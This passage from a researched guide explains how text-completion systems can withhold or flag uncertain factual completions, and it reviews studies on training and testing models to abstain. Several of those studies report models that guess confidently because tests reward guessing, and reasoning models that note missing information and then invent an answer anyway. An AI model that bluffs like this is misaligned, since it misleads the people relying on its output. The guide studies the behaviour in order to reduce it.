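The system should mark a token when q is between 0.3 and 0.7. Below 0.3, the token has negative value whether or not it is marked, so the system should leave it out. For example, if 40% of the samples named Anna Weber as mayor (q = 0.4), her name would have a value of −0.2 unmarked and 0.1 marked, so the system should mark it. If only 20% named her, the system should stop before the name.

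The full system aligns the draft with each sampled program as a whole rather than token by token, because a change early in a program shifts everything after it. It adds a penalty for each separate place the user has to edit, which groups neighbouring marks together, and it marks only complete units of code. There are far too many possible sets of marks to try them all, so the system finds the best marks for each sampled program separately, then adjusts the scoring until the same set is best for every program or it has to settle for an approximation.

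Johnson and colleagues tested R-U-SURE on 45,000 completion tasks in four programming languages, using the code that actually came next to determine which tokens needed editing. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if the system marks most of the necessary edits and little else. R-U-SURE scored 72.1 out of 100, compared with 64.4 for the best rule based on token probabilities.

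R-U-SURE's advantage was much smaller on the researchers' own measure of usefulness. It gained 84.4 points over a draft without marks. A simple rule that marked code once the draft's cumulative probability fell below a cutoff gained 83.5. Marking as much as the system's rules allowed gained 81.8, even though that approach had an F1 score of only 12.7. Almost any marking scores well because the measure is calculated as if users check whatever is marked. No programmers took part in the test, so it can't show whether they would check the marks.

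A second version of the system shortens the draft instead of marking it, and also balanced correct against incorrect text better than simpler rules. A third version lists the functions a programmer is likely to need, even when the code around them is unpredictable. Its lists contained on average 3.56 correct tokens and 2.10 incorrect ones, compared with 1.18 and 3.04 for a list of every function call in the draft. An editor could use such a list to open the relevant documentation when it has no completion worth showing.

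R-U-SURE took between one second and one minute per suggestion, which is too slow for inline use. Johnson and colleagues trained a faster model to imitate it and reported comparable accuracy. Like other methods that compare samples, both versions miss errors that the suggestion model repeats in every sample.

### Whether people act on a warning

The evidence on simple confidence flags is older and comes from a small group. In the second stage of Levy and colleagues' study, software pre-filled many of the labels, and 85% of those labels were correct. Five clinicians also saw a flag beside each one, a star for high confidence or an exclamation mark on a red background for low confidence. The flags were informative, since 90% of the high-confidence labels were correct, compared with 70% of the low-confidence ones.

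The flags made no noticeable difference to how often the clinicians corrected wrong labels. Across all groups with pre-filled labels, the median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong ones unchanged. One participant admitted to paying little attention to the symbols. A group of five is too small to rule out a modest effect, but a plausible explanation is that seven in ten low-confidence labels were correct, which gave clinicians good reason to stop checking them.

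Highlighting doubtful tokens in code has had mixed results. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues found no advantage in highlighting tokens by the model's uncertainty alone. Johnson and colleagues report that, in the same research, highlighting where programmers were predicted to make edits significantly reduced editing time, and users strongly preferred these highlights. But the predictions came from a model trained on records of people editing solutions to one programming problem, and a builder won't have records like that for a rare topic.

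HILDE, a newer tool, lets programmers click on a highlighted token to see the model's alternatives, with a short explanation of each. It also tries to highlight only decisions that matter. Highlighting by entropy alone marks too many harmless choices, such as variable names, and misses outdated functions to which the model assigns high probability because they are popular. A second language model therefore rates how much each alternative would change the program, and HILDE uses these ratings to raise or lower the uncertainty score.

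Eighteen programmers each completed two security-related tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same code model. Their code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HILDE, 31% fewer than the 3.89 with the ordinary assistant. They made 42 deliberate security repairs, 71% of them with HILDE. They also took about twice as long to accept a suggestion with HILDE, 76 seconds compared with 36. The delay may be worthwhile for code that stores passwords, but hardly anyone would accept it when writing an email.

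Anaya González and colleagues tested highlights, alternatives and explanations together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Its findings on trust are unclear because the text reports higher trust in AI-generated code with HILDE, but the average it gives for HILDE is lower (3.39 compared with 3.72).

Alternatives are of limited help on weakly supported topics because they come from the same model as the draft. In one task, no HILDE user fully secured the code against a particular way of reaching files outside a permitted folder. One person using the ordinary assistant did, after reading outside documentation. If a model never learned who the mayor is, its alternatives to "Anna Weber" will be more surnames. Repetition among alternatives can also mislead people. When a pattern kept appearing in the ordinary assistant's suggestions, five participants took the repetition as a sign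 that the pattern was correct.

There is less evidence on verbal hedges for completions. Anaya González and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues showing that expressing uncertainty in ordinary language reduces over-reliance on language models' responses. People have some reason to weigh a hedge when reading a response, but they may not read it at all when accepting a half-sentence while typing, so hedges in completions need a separate experiment.

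Suggestions can also change how people work where the system offers none. Levy and colleagues looked at terms their software had no label for. Clinicians who had pre-filled labels elsewhere in the notes picked out a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for clinicians who had none. But those with pre-filled labels believed the labels had made it easier to find the rest. Writers could similarly take less care over topics where the system offers no completion if it completes other passages in the document.

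### Looking it up before giving up

Retrieval can let a system show a correct completion instead of withholding one, but only if it finds the right source. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, using application programming interfaces (APIs), the functions a program calls to use other software. They wrote 622 short Python tasks, each requiring one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, and counted how often each function appeared in a large public collection of code.

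In the selective version of their system, the model first drafts the function call. The system fetches documentation if the function's name isn't in an index of real functions, or if any token in the name has a probability below 0.8. The model then drafts the call again with the documentation in its prompt. The table gives the share of valid calls for GPT-4o, meaning those that fit the function's required format:

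| Occurrences of the function in public code | No documentation | Always fetched | Fetched only when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 93.7% | 54.6% | 94.2% |
| 11 to 100 | 78.7% | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| 10 or fewer | 38.6% | 47.9% | 55.4% |

Fetching documentation every time helped the model with rare functions but made it much worse at common ones, because irrelevant pages led it away from calls it already knew. The researchers had set their search tool to include the right page only half the time. In tests with a smaller model, the tool had to find the right page more than 80% of the time before fetching stopped hurting performance on common functions. When that model always received the right page, a short specification of the function raised valid calls from 41.8% to 86.8% across all tasks. Improving the search may therefore help as much as improving the trigger.

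The two checks also miss some errors. GPT-4o's first drafts were invalid for 61.4% of the rare functions, but the system fetched documentation for only 50.6%. At least one rare call in ten was therefore invalid but passed both checks. This can happen when the model uses a real function in the wrong way. After selective fetching, 44.6% of the rare calls were still invalid, so a suggestion system would need another check before showing the second draft.

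Current models cover more functions than GPT-4o did in 2024, but new functions will always be rare at first. A code tool can check a function name against a complete index, but no such index exists for village mayors. Jain and colleagues warn that drafting, searching and drafting again may be too slow when response time is crucial. An inline system could search in the background while the user types and show the completion only at the next pause.

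Searching can also make a model less likely to abstain when it has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it reduced correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. If every mistake counts equally, these figures make search worthwhile unless more than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. That threshold changes if a false statement does more harm than a missing one.

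How often models abstained depended heavily on the kind of evidence retrieved. Six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every relevant page seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when the pages indicated only that no answer existed. Pages of the second kind made up 13% to 22% of search results, since people rarely write a page to say that a fact, such as a mayor's name, is unavailable.

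Xie and colleagues found that telling models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The results may differ for facts that exist but appear on no available page, because the study's unanswerable questions were about future events, false premises or missing context. GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain after a series of questions it could answer, and a suggestion system that has just completed several easy sentences is in a similar situation. The system should therefore check explicitly whether a retrieved page states the fact, rather than relying on the model to detect a failed search.

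### How users interpret a missing suggestion

Some users see censorship when a search engine withholds suggestions. In July 2024, Google responded to that accusation over the missing Trump predictions in a series of posts on X. Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Autocomplete Functionality Amid User Concerns* reports that Google blamed outdated protections and a bug, which it said had affected both sides of politics, including searches for Barack Obama. Even "vice president k" had produced no predictions, though Kamala Harris was vice president at the time.

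Google also replied that autocomplete is "just a tool to help you complete a search quickly" and that people can search for whatever they want regardless of its predictions. Search engines had used this defence before. Hazen and colleagues cite a 2016 statement that suppressing a suggestion does not change the results or stop anyone from submitting the query.

The defence is correct about access, and it shows why withholding suggestions is usually the least harmful error in search. But it doesn't address the complaint that suggestions influence what people look for. Users also can't tell whether a missing suggestion is due to a bug, a safety rule, low traffic or political bias. A short note such as "Suggestions are off for this topic" would at least distinguish a deliberate decision from a fault, much as Google's warning banners do for search results. Companies have a reason to keep the details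 vague, since Hazen and colleagues point out that a full explanation would help manipulators get around the rules.

Removing only some suggestions about a person can also make a search engine appear to promote them, even when every removal follows the policy. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a polarising public figure whose name is followed by "is". Before filtering, the suggestions call the person a liar, a joke, evil, a moron, wrong and dumb. After the filter removes these, the next candidates move up, and the list reads "is back", "is right", "is awesome", "is king", "is great" and "is from where".

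Hazen and colleagues propose showing only suggestions that express no positive or negative opinion. In their example, that would leave "is from where" and perhaps "is back". For a little-known person, it could easily leave nothing, because few people have searched for anything neutral about them. In that case, an empty list is still better than a one-sided one. Hazen and colleagues leave open whether users would find neutral lists more helpful.

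Skew can also come from the people who report suggestions. If most of a search engine's users favour one party, they will report more insults against its politicians, and moderators will remove more of those insults. Hazen and colleagues therefore recommend that moderators who remove a reported query also update the detection model to suppress the same wording about other people. A builder can test for this skew by putting different politicians' names into the same phrases and comparing which ones the filter removes.

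## Training a model to abstain and testing the result

Scores, thresholds and lookups operate outside the language model. A builder can also train the model itself to abstain when it lacks the answer. How well this works depends on how training and testing score abstentions, and most popular tests give no credit for them.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with even a 1% chance of guessing a village mayor's name scores 0.01 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring is why models still state plausible falsehoods after years of work on the problem. Developers compare and select models by such scores, so a model that guesses ranks above an otherwise identical one that admits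 uncertainty. Nine of the ten widely used tests reviewed in the paper gave no credit for abstaining.

The rest of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and it applies directly to completions. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an autocomplete system finishing "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A system trained on error-free text should spell every word correctly but may still invent the date.

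To show why, they compare writing a statement with judging one. Take an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then:

share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share misjudged − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and under the training text. A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 40% of statements about birthdays and δ is zero, at least 79% of the birthday statements it generates will be false.

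Kalai and colleagues also use counts to derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once to estimate how much a sample had missed. A village mayor's name that appears only once, in the minutes of a council meeting, is the same kind of fact.

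This result applies to a model that completes everything in proportion to its training text, before any further training. It doesn't make false completions inevitable in a product because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a system could answer from a fixed database and return "I don't know" for everything else. A suggestion system can avoid the bound by showing nothing, provided it can identify which completions to withhold.

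### A stated penalty for errors

The remedy they propose is to tell the model how the test treats mistakes. Each question would carry an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns this on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3, and 0.9 means 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) Penalizing errors is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues extend it by proposing that the question state the penalty, so that one model can guess in an exam and abstain elsewhere. They also propose that popular tests adopt the rule, not just specialist ones.

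In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested what this would change. They put 4,326 factual questions to four models released in 2025, then added a simple safeguard: the model answers twice, and if it judges the two answers inconsistent, it abstains. These are the approximate shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, worked out from the published scores:

| Model | One answer: right / wrong / abstained | With the safeguard: right / wrong / abstained |
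|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it, but it raises every score when each error is penalized by 1 point.

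When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard performed better even with no penalty. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the gain came from giving the model a second attempt. With no penalty, the researchers changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

### Objections to the scoring argument

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with stated penalties of 0.1 to 100 points per error and found that the models hardly changed how often they abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models kept answering even when abstaining would almost always have been the better choice. Explicitly telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made no real difference.

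Kalai and colleagues found a larger effect. Their four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and stating a 1-point penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. Kumaran and colleagues found the same trend in Gemma 3 27B, which by default abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39% but abstained more when told to use a higher threshold. These studies used different models and questions, which may explain much of the disagreement. The results agree when penalties are large, though. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models in the 2026 paper scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

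Wang and colleagues therefore made the decision outside the model, applying the break-even rule to the confidence it stated. On the hard exam with high penalties, this raised GPT-5-mini's adjusted score from −0.54 to −0.09 and improved the other nine models' scores too. All ten still scored below zero because their stated confidence was far too high, differing from their actual accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points. An outside threshold can't help much when the stated confidence is that inaccurate, unless someone recalibrates it first.

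*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, but doesn't separate them by experiment. A builder would want to know which matters more, since retrieval addresses missing knowledge and a new reward addresses guessing. Kalai and colleagues themselves also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold and that the harm of an error depends on context.

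Training can also encourage a suggestion system to guess. Training a model to predict the next word of an email doesn't reward it for stopping before a name, and rewarding it when users accept its suggestions also rewards any wrong name that a user believes.

### Labels, rewards and stated confidence

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to include abstentions in its training examples. Developers ask the model a set of questions, check its answers, and write "I don't know" as the correct response wherever it failed. R-Tuning is a well-known method of this kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that collecting these labels takes considerable resources and that the labels fit only the version of the model that produced them. A text suggestion model would need a "suggest nothing" marker instead of "I don't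 know".

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring whatever the current model does. A method called TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If abstaining earns r instead of 0, answering pays only when:

p > (1 + r)/2

A reward of −0.5 for abstaining should produce a model that answers whenever it has at least a 25% chance of being right, and a reward of 0.5 should raise that threshold to 75%. Zhang and colleagues trained models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, but the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen 2.5 answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the questions at the three rewards, respectively. A builder can't rely on this reward to set how often suggestions appear.

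Other methods train the model to state a confidence and leave the choice of threshold for later. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewards based only on right and wrong often make calibration worse, and adds a penalty for misstated confidence:

reward = v − (p − v)²

Here v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.04 if it states 0.2 and −0.45 if it states 0.9. Whatever the real chance, the model earns the highest average reward by stating it, and better answers still earn more.

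*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same formula from the threshold rule. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, and let the model answer whenever its stated confidence is at least t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is:

[1 + v − (p − v)²] / 2

This equals the reward above up to a constant and a factor of one half, so training on it prepares a model for every threshold at once.

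*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow a confidence target written in the prompt, so that one model could work for both a quiz and a medical form. An earlier attempt by other researchers failed to make models behave differently for different targets.

### One missing payphone rate

A model may already detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Li and Gu give the example of a problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, with the initial rate left out. When Qwen3 4B's written reasoning mentioned a missing premise like this, the model still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

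In Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, the remedy is to train on that single problem. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, gets an extra instruction to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain if it isn't. The model in training, the student, gets no such instruction. At each of ten updates, the student writes 32 attempts at the payphone problem, and the method compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at every position:

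Σ s(v) log [s(v) / q(v)]

The sum is over every possible token v, where s(v) is the token's probability under the student and q(v) is its probability under the teacher. It is zero where the two distributions match and large where the student assigns high probability to a token that has low probability under the teacher, such as the start of an invented rate. Training lowers the average of this sum, so the student learns to behave as if it had the instruction, without anyone having to supply a correct answer.

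The test had 744 questions in mathematics, history and science. The published percentages imply that 340 were answerable and 404 were not, which gives these counts:

| Model | Version | Right answers | Right abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Original | 288 | 216 | 1 |
| | With the instruction | 281 | 281 | 2 |
| | Trained on one problem | 285 | 259 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 308 | 190 | 0 |
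| | With the instruction | 307 | 302 | 2 |
| | Trained on one problem | 296 | 348 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 313 | 193 | 0 |
| | With the instruction | 306 | 318 | 0 |
| | Trained on one problem | 303 | 347 | 9 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the instruction alone added 112 correct abstentions and lost one correct answer. With training, the totals were 158 and 12, so training accounts for 46 of the added abstentions and 11 of the lost answers. For the smallest model, the kind most likely to be fast enough to run between keystrokes, the instruction worked better than the training.

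The choice of problem also mattered. With two problems from the middle of Li and Gu's ranking, the model needlessly abstained on 6.5% and 6.8% of answerable questions, about twice as often as with the payphone problem. Two from the bottom produced almost no gain. Restoring the missing rate to the payphone problem removed the benefit, so the method seems to depend on the missing information.

A prefix about a village's mayor has no missing premise to detect, so the method may not help there. After training, these models also wrote 1,600 to 2,500 tokens of reasoning per unanswerable question, far too many for an inline suggestion. The method looks more useful for a drafting assistant asked to write a paragraph.

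### Keeping the threshold outside the model

Zhang and colleagues question whether a model needs to learn to abstain. Their method, TAPS, first trains a model only to give more correct answers. It then filters those answers using a separate confidence score, with a threshold that the developer can change at any time.

To compare a threshold-based system fairly with one trained to abstain, researchers adjusted the threshold until both systems answered the same share of questions. At equal coverage, one system can make fewer errors only by giving better answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects a net 5 of those errors and abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it originally got wrong. That leaves 40 − 5 − 24 = 11 errors among 70 answers, or 15.7%.

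Zhang and colleagues split TruthRL's results this way and found that its advantage came from better answers. The model was no better at choosing what to withhold than a filter based on a good outside score, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated samples disagree in meaning. About 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model got wrong, compared with 85% for the filter, so with either method roughly one abstention in six withheld a correct answer.

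The table compares average error rates over three models and three sets of factual questions. The filters use a probe trained on the model's activations.

| Method | Share of questions answered | Its error rate | Filter on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO, which adjusts its rewards during training | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
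| TruthRL, with 0 for abstaining | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

TAPS with the probe improves only slightly on TruthRL. It had fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons across TruthRL's three reward settings, and most of its average advantage came from the one reasoning model tested. Its adjustable threshold matters more for a suggestion system. A mail program and a medical form can share one model with different thresholds, and a builder can tighten the threshold for rare topics without retraining. The probe also adds almost no time. But accuracy training can weaken the model's confidence signals, so the builder has to refit the probe afterwards. TAPS still got a quarter of its answers wrong at TruthRL's coverage, so none of these systems was ready to complete factual sentences unaided.

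### Reasoning models and AbstentionBench

Training a model to give correct answers can make it worse at declining to answer. The broadest evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out essential information, such as one that asks for a dog's drug dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

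Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unknowable questions but almost never abstained correctly on a medical set with missing details. Larger models did barely better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training, even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training targeted. The two reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, much as Qwen3 did with the payphone.

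Letting models reason more generally made abstention even worse, though the effect can be slight. In their study of over-searching, Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high. Correct answers rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, while correct abstentions fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. Training probably has a larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one open model through its training stages and found that the stage rewarding verifiably correct answers reduced abstention.

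AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are old. It focused on missed abstentions because those models seldom abstained without reason. Li and Gu's counts show that training for abstention changes that balance, so a test of a newly trained model has to measure both missed and unnecessary abstentions.

More recent results still show large differences between models. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and reports how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. According to the blog Live in the Future, the rate in spring 2026 was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The blog puts GPT-5.5's accuracy at 57%, so it would have answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. A model with the same accuracy and Claude's rate would have answered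 about 15% wrongly. All three companies have since released stronger models, but a model that knows more doesn't necessarily abstain more readily, so a builder would need to check the current figures.

### From questions to completions

All of these tests use complete questions. The model can reply "I don't know", and the grader has one answer to check. A suggestion system works from a partial sentence, shows nothing when confidence is low, and may combine the model with a trigger, a filter and a lookup. Few tests measure factual completions under those conditions. A good score on question tests is a reason to try a model in a suggestion system, but it doesn't show how often the finished product will insert a wrong name.

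The product itself therefore needs to be tested. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) shows one way to do this for question answering. It sends retrieval products questions without mentioning a scoring rule, so it measures abstention as customers experience it. Afterwards it gives 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence.

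A builder can derive the penalty for a wrong completion from the time lost to errors. In the earlier example, accepting a completion saved 4 seconds, but a wrong one took 60 seconds to correct, for a net loss of 56 seconds. The penalty for a wrong completion should therefore be 14 times the reward for a right one, and showing a completion saves time on average only when it is more than 93.3% likely to be right.

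### Choosing the test prefixes

The test needs several kinds of topic, because each can reveal a different failure.

| Topic | Example | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Common | The capital of France | The system withholds completions it could get right |
| Rare but real | The mayor of a village of 300 people | The system shows a plausible guess |
| Newer than the model | An organisation founded last month | The system uses outdated or unrelated facts |
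| Invented | The mayor of a village that doesn't exist | The system makes up a fact |

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses a similar mix for chatbots: fabricated subjects, events after the model's training, facts that are hard to find, and questions with the necessary context withheld. To test withheld context, a builder can remove a municipality's page from the searchable documents and check whether the system stops suggesting the completion.

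Completions about invented topics are easy to grade, since any specific fact in them is wrong. Invented topics may be too easy a test, though, because models decline more readily when they don't recognise a name. For a related reason, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* includes obscure but real subjects alongside unanswerable ones, to separate what a model can't retrieve from what nobody could answer. A suggestion system that withholds completions about invented villages still needs to be tested on real ones. The invented names should be new for each test, because a published list soon ends up in search results and training text.

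For each topic, the builder should write ordinary sentences and cut them off at several points, both before and after the topic's name. Some of the cut sentences should call for a fact and others for a harmless phrase. If a sentence begins "The mayor of" and names an invented village, the completion "will arrive at noon" may be acceptable in a novel, so graders need a rule for which completions count as factual claims.

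### When 5% hides 30%

Suppose the test has 1,000 prefixes, 800 on common topics and 200 on rare ones. The system shows 600 completions, and 30 are wrong. The builder also drafts the 400 completions that the system withheld and has people check them.

| | Common topics | Rare topics | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Completions shown | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong among shown | 21 (3.7%) | 9 (30%) | 30 (5%) |
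| Completions withheld | 230 | 170 | 400 |
| Right among withheld | 161 (70%) | 34 (20%) | 195 (49%) |

The overall error rate is 5%, which would meet many builders' targets. But the filter exists to prevent errors on rare topics, where the rate is 30%. Rare topics make up only one in twenty of the completions shown, so the overall rate mostly reflects performance on other topics.

The system also withheld 161 correct drafts on common topics. A stricter threshold for all topics would reduce errors on rare topics but withhold more correct drafts on common ones. The builder needs a stricter threshold for rare topics and a looser one for common topics.

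If users accept every completion they see and each error subtracts 14 points, the system scores 570 − 14 × 30 = 150 points. Common topics contribute 255 points and rare topics −105. Until the filter improves, showing nothing on rare topics would raise the score, but users would lose 21 right completions.

The overall error rate can fall while the error rate on rare topics rises. For example, a system might make 21 errors on 570 completions about common topics and 9 on 30 about rare ones. If a new version makes 12 errors in each group, the overall rate falls from 5% to 4%, but the rate on rare topics rises from 30% to 40%. The overall rate also depends on how often rare topics come up. If a news event raised their share of the completions shown from 5% to 25%, the original system's overall error rate would roughly double to 10%, even with the same error rate in each group.

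Thirty completions are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. With 9 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%. To measure a rate near 30% to within about five percentage points, the builder needs around 320 shown completions. This system shows a completion for only 15% of rare prefixes, so the test would need more than 2,000 rare prefixes.

Comparing two versions also requires equal coverage. Zhang and colleagues describe one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might do just as well if it answered only its most confident 5%. A builder can adjust the thresholds until both versions show the same share of completions on each kind of topic, then count the errors.

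### Graders and repeated runs

A language model can grade thousands of completions quickly, but its mistakes can distort the measured error rate when few completions are wrong. The grader that Kirichenko and colleagues used to detect abstentions agreed with people 88% of the time. If a grader of factual accuracy were right 88% of the time on both right and wrong completions, it would wrongly reject about 68 of the 570 right completions in the example and catch about 26 of the 30 wrong ones. The measured error rate would then be nearly 16% instead of 5%. People should check every flagged completion and a random sample of the rest, using a municipal record or similar source for rare facts.

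A single run of each test isn't enough, because many systems generate text partly at random and search results change from hour to hour, as the audit of Google's warning banners showed. If a completion is wrong in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the error, while 20 runs have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. The builder should record how often each prefix produces an error, because a consistent error about one village needs a different repair from occasional errors about ten.

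Repeated runs don't enlarge the sample of topics. If 200 villages are each tested five times, the sample size is still 200, and a margin of error based on 1,000 would be too narrow. It is best to average the runs for each village before calculating the margin of error.

### Separate results by language and group

A topic can be common in one language and rare in another. The name of a mayor in rural Kenya, for example, may appear in Swahili reports but hardly anywhere in English. Testers should therefore write the same facts in each language the product supports and report the error rate, the coverage and the share of correct completions withheld for each language. Low coverage alone doesn't show whether the system is properly cautious or is withholding good completions from people who write in that language.

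Scoring a completion by its sequence probability can cause a system to withhold names from less common languages more often, because models often split these names into more tokens and each extra token lowers the score. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a name with two tokens scores 0.81 and one with five scores 0.59. A threshold of 0.7 would show the shorter name and hide the longer one. Averaging the probability over tokens removes this particular difference.

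To test whether a filter treats groups of people equally, a builder can change only the name, religion or home region in a sentence. Hazen and colleagues' work on search suggestions implies a similar test for politicians. The facts about each group have to be equally well documented, or the test will measure differences in evidence instead of how the filter treats the group. A real product, however, will often have less evidence about some groups, and its users will notice the missing suggestions whatever the cause. The test report should therefore include one comparison using matched facts, to find faults in the filter, and another using facts sampled from ordinary use, to find out who gets fewer or worse completions.

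Groups of users can have different experiences with the system even when they write about the same topics. Someone writing in a second language may be less likely to notice a wrong idiom, and a newcomer to an area may be less likely to notice that a suggestion names the wrong official. Measuring these differences requires volunteers who agree to share their background, because guessing it from what people type would create a privacy problem.

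Some differences between groups will appear by chance. If a builder compares 20 groups that the system treats identically, using the usual 5% significance level, on average one will look different. When a group looks different, the builder should test it again with new prefixes before changing its threshold.
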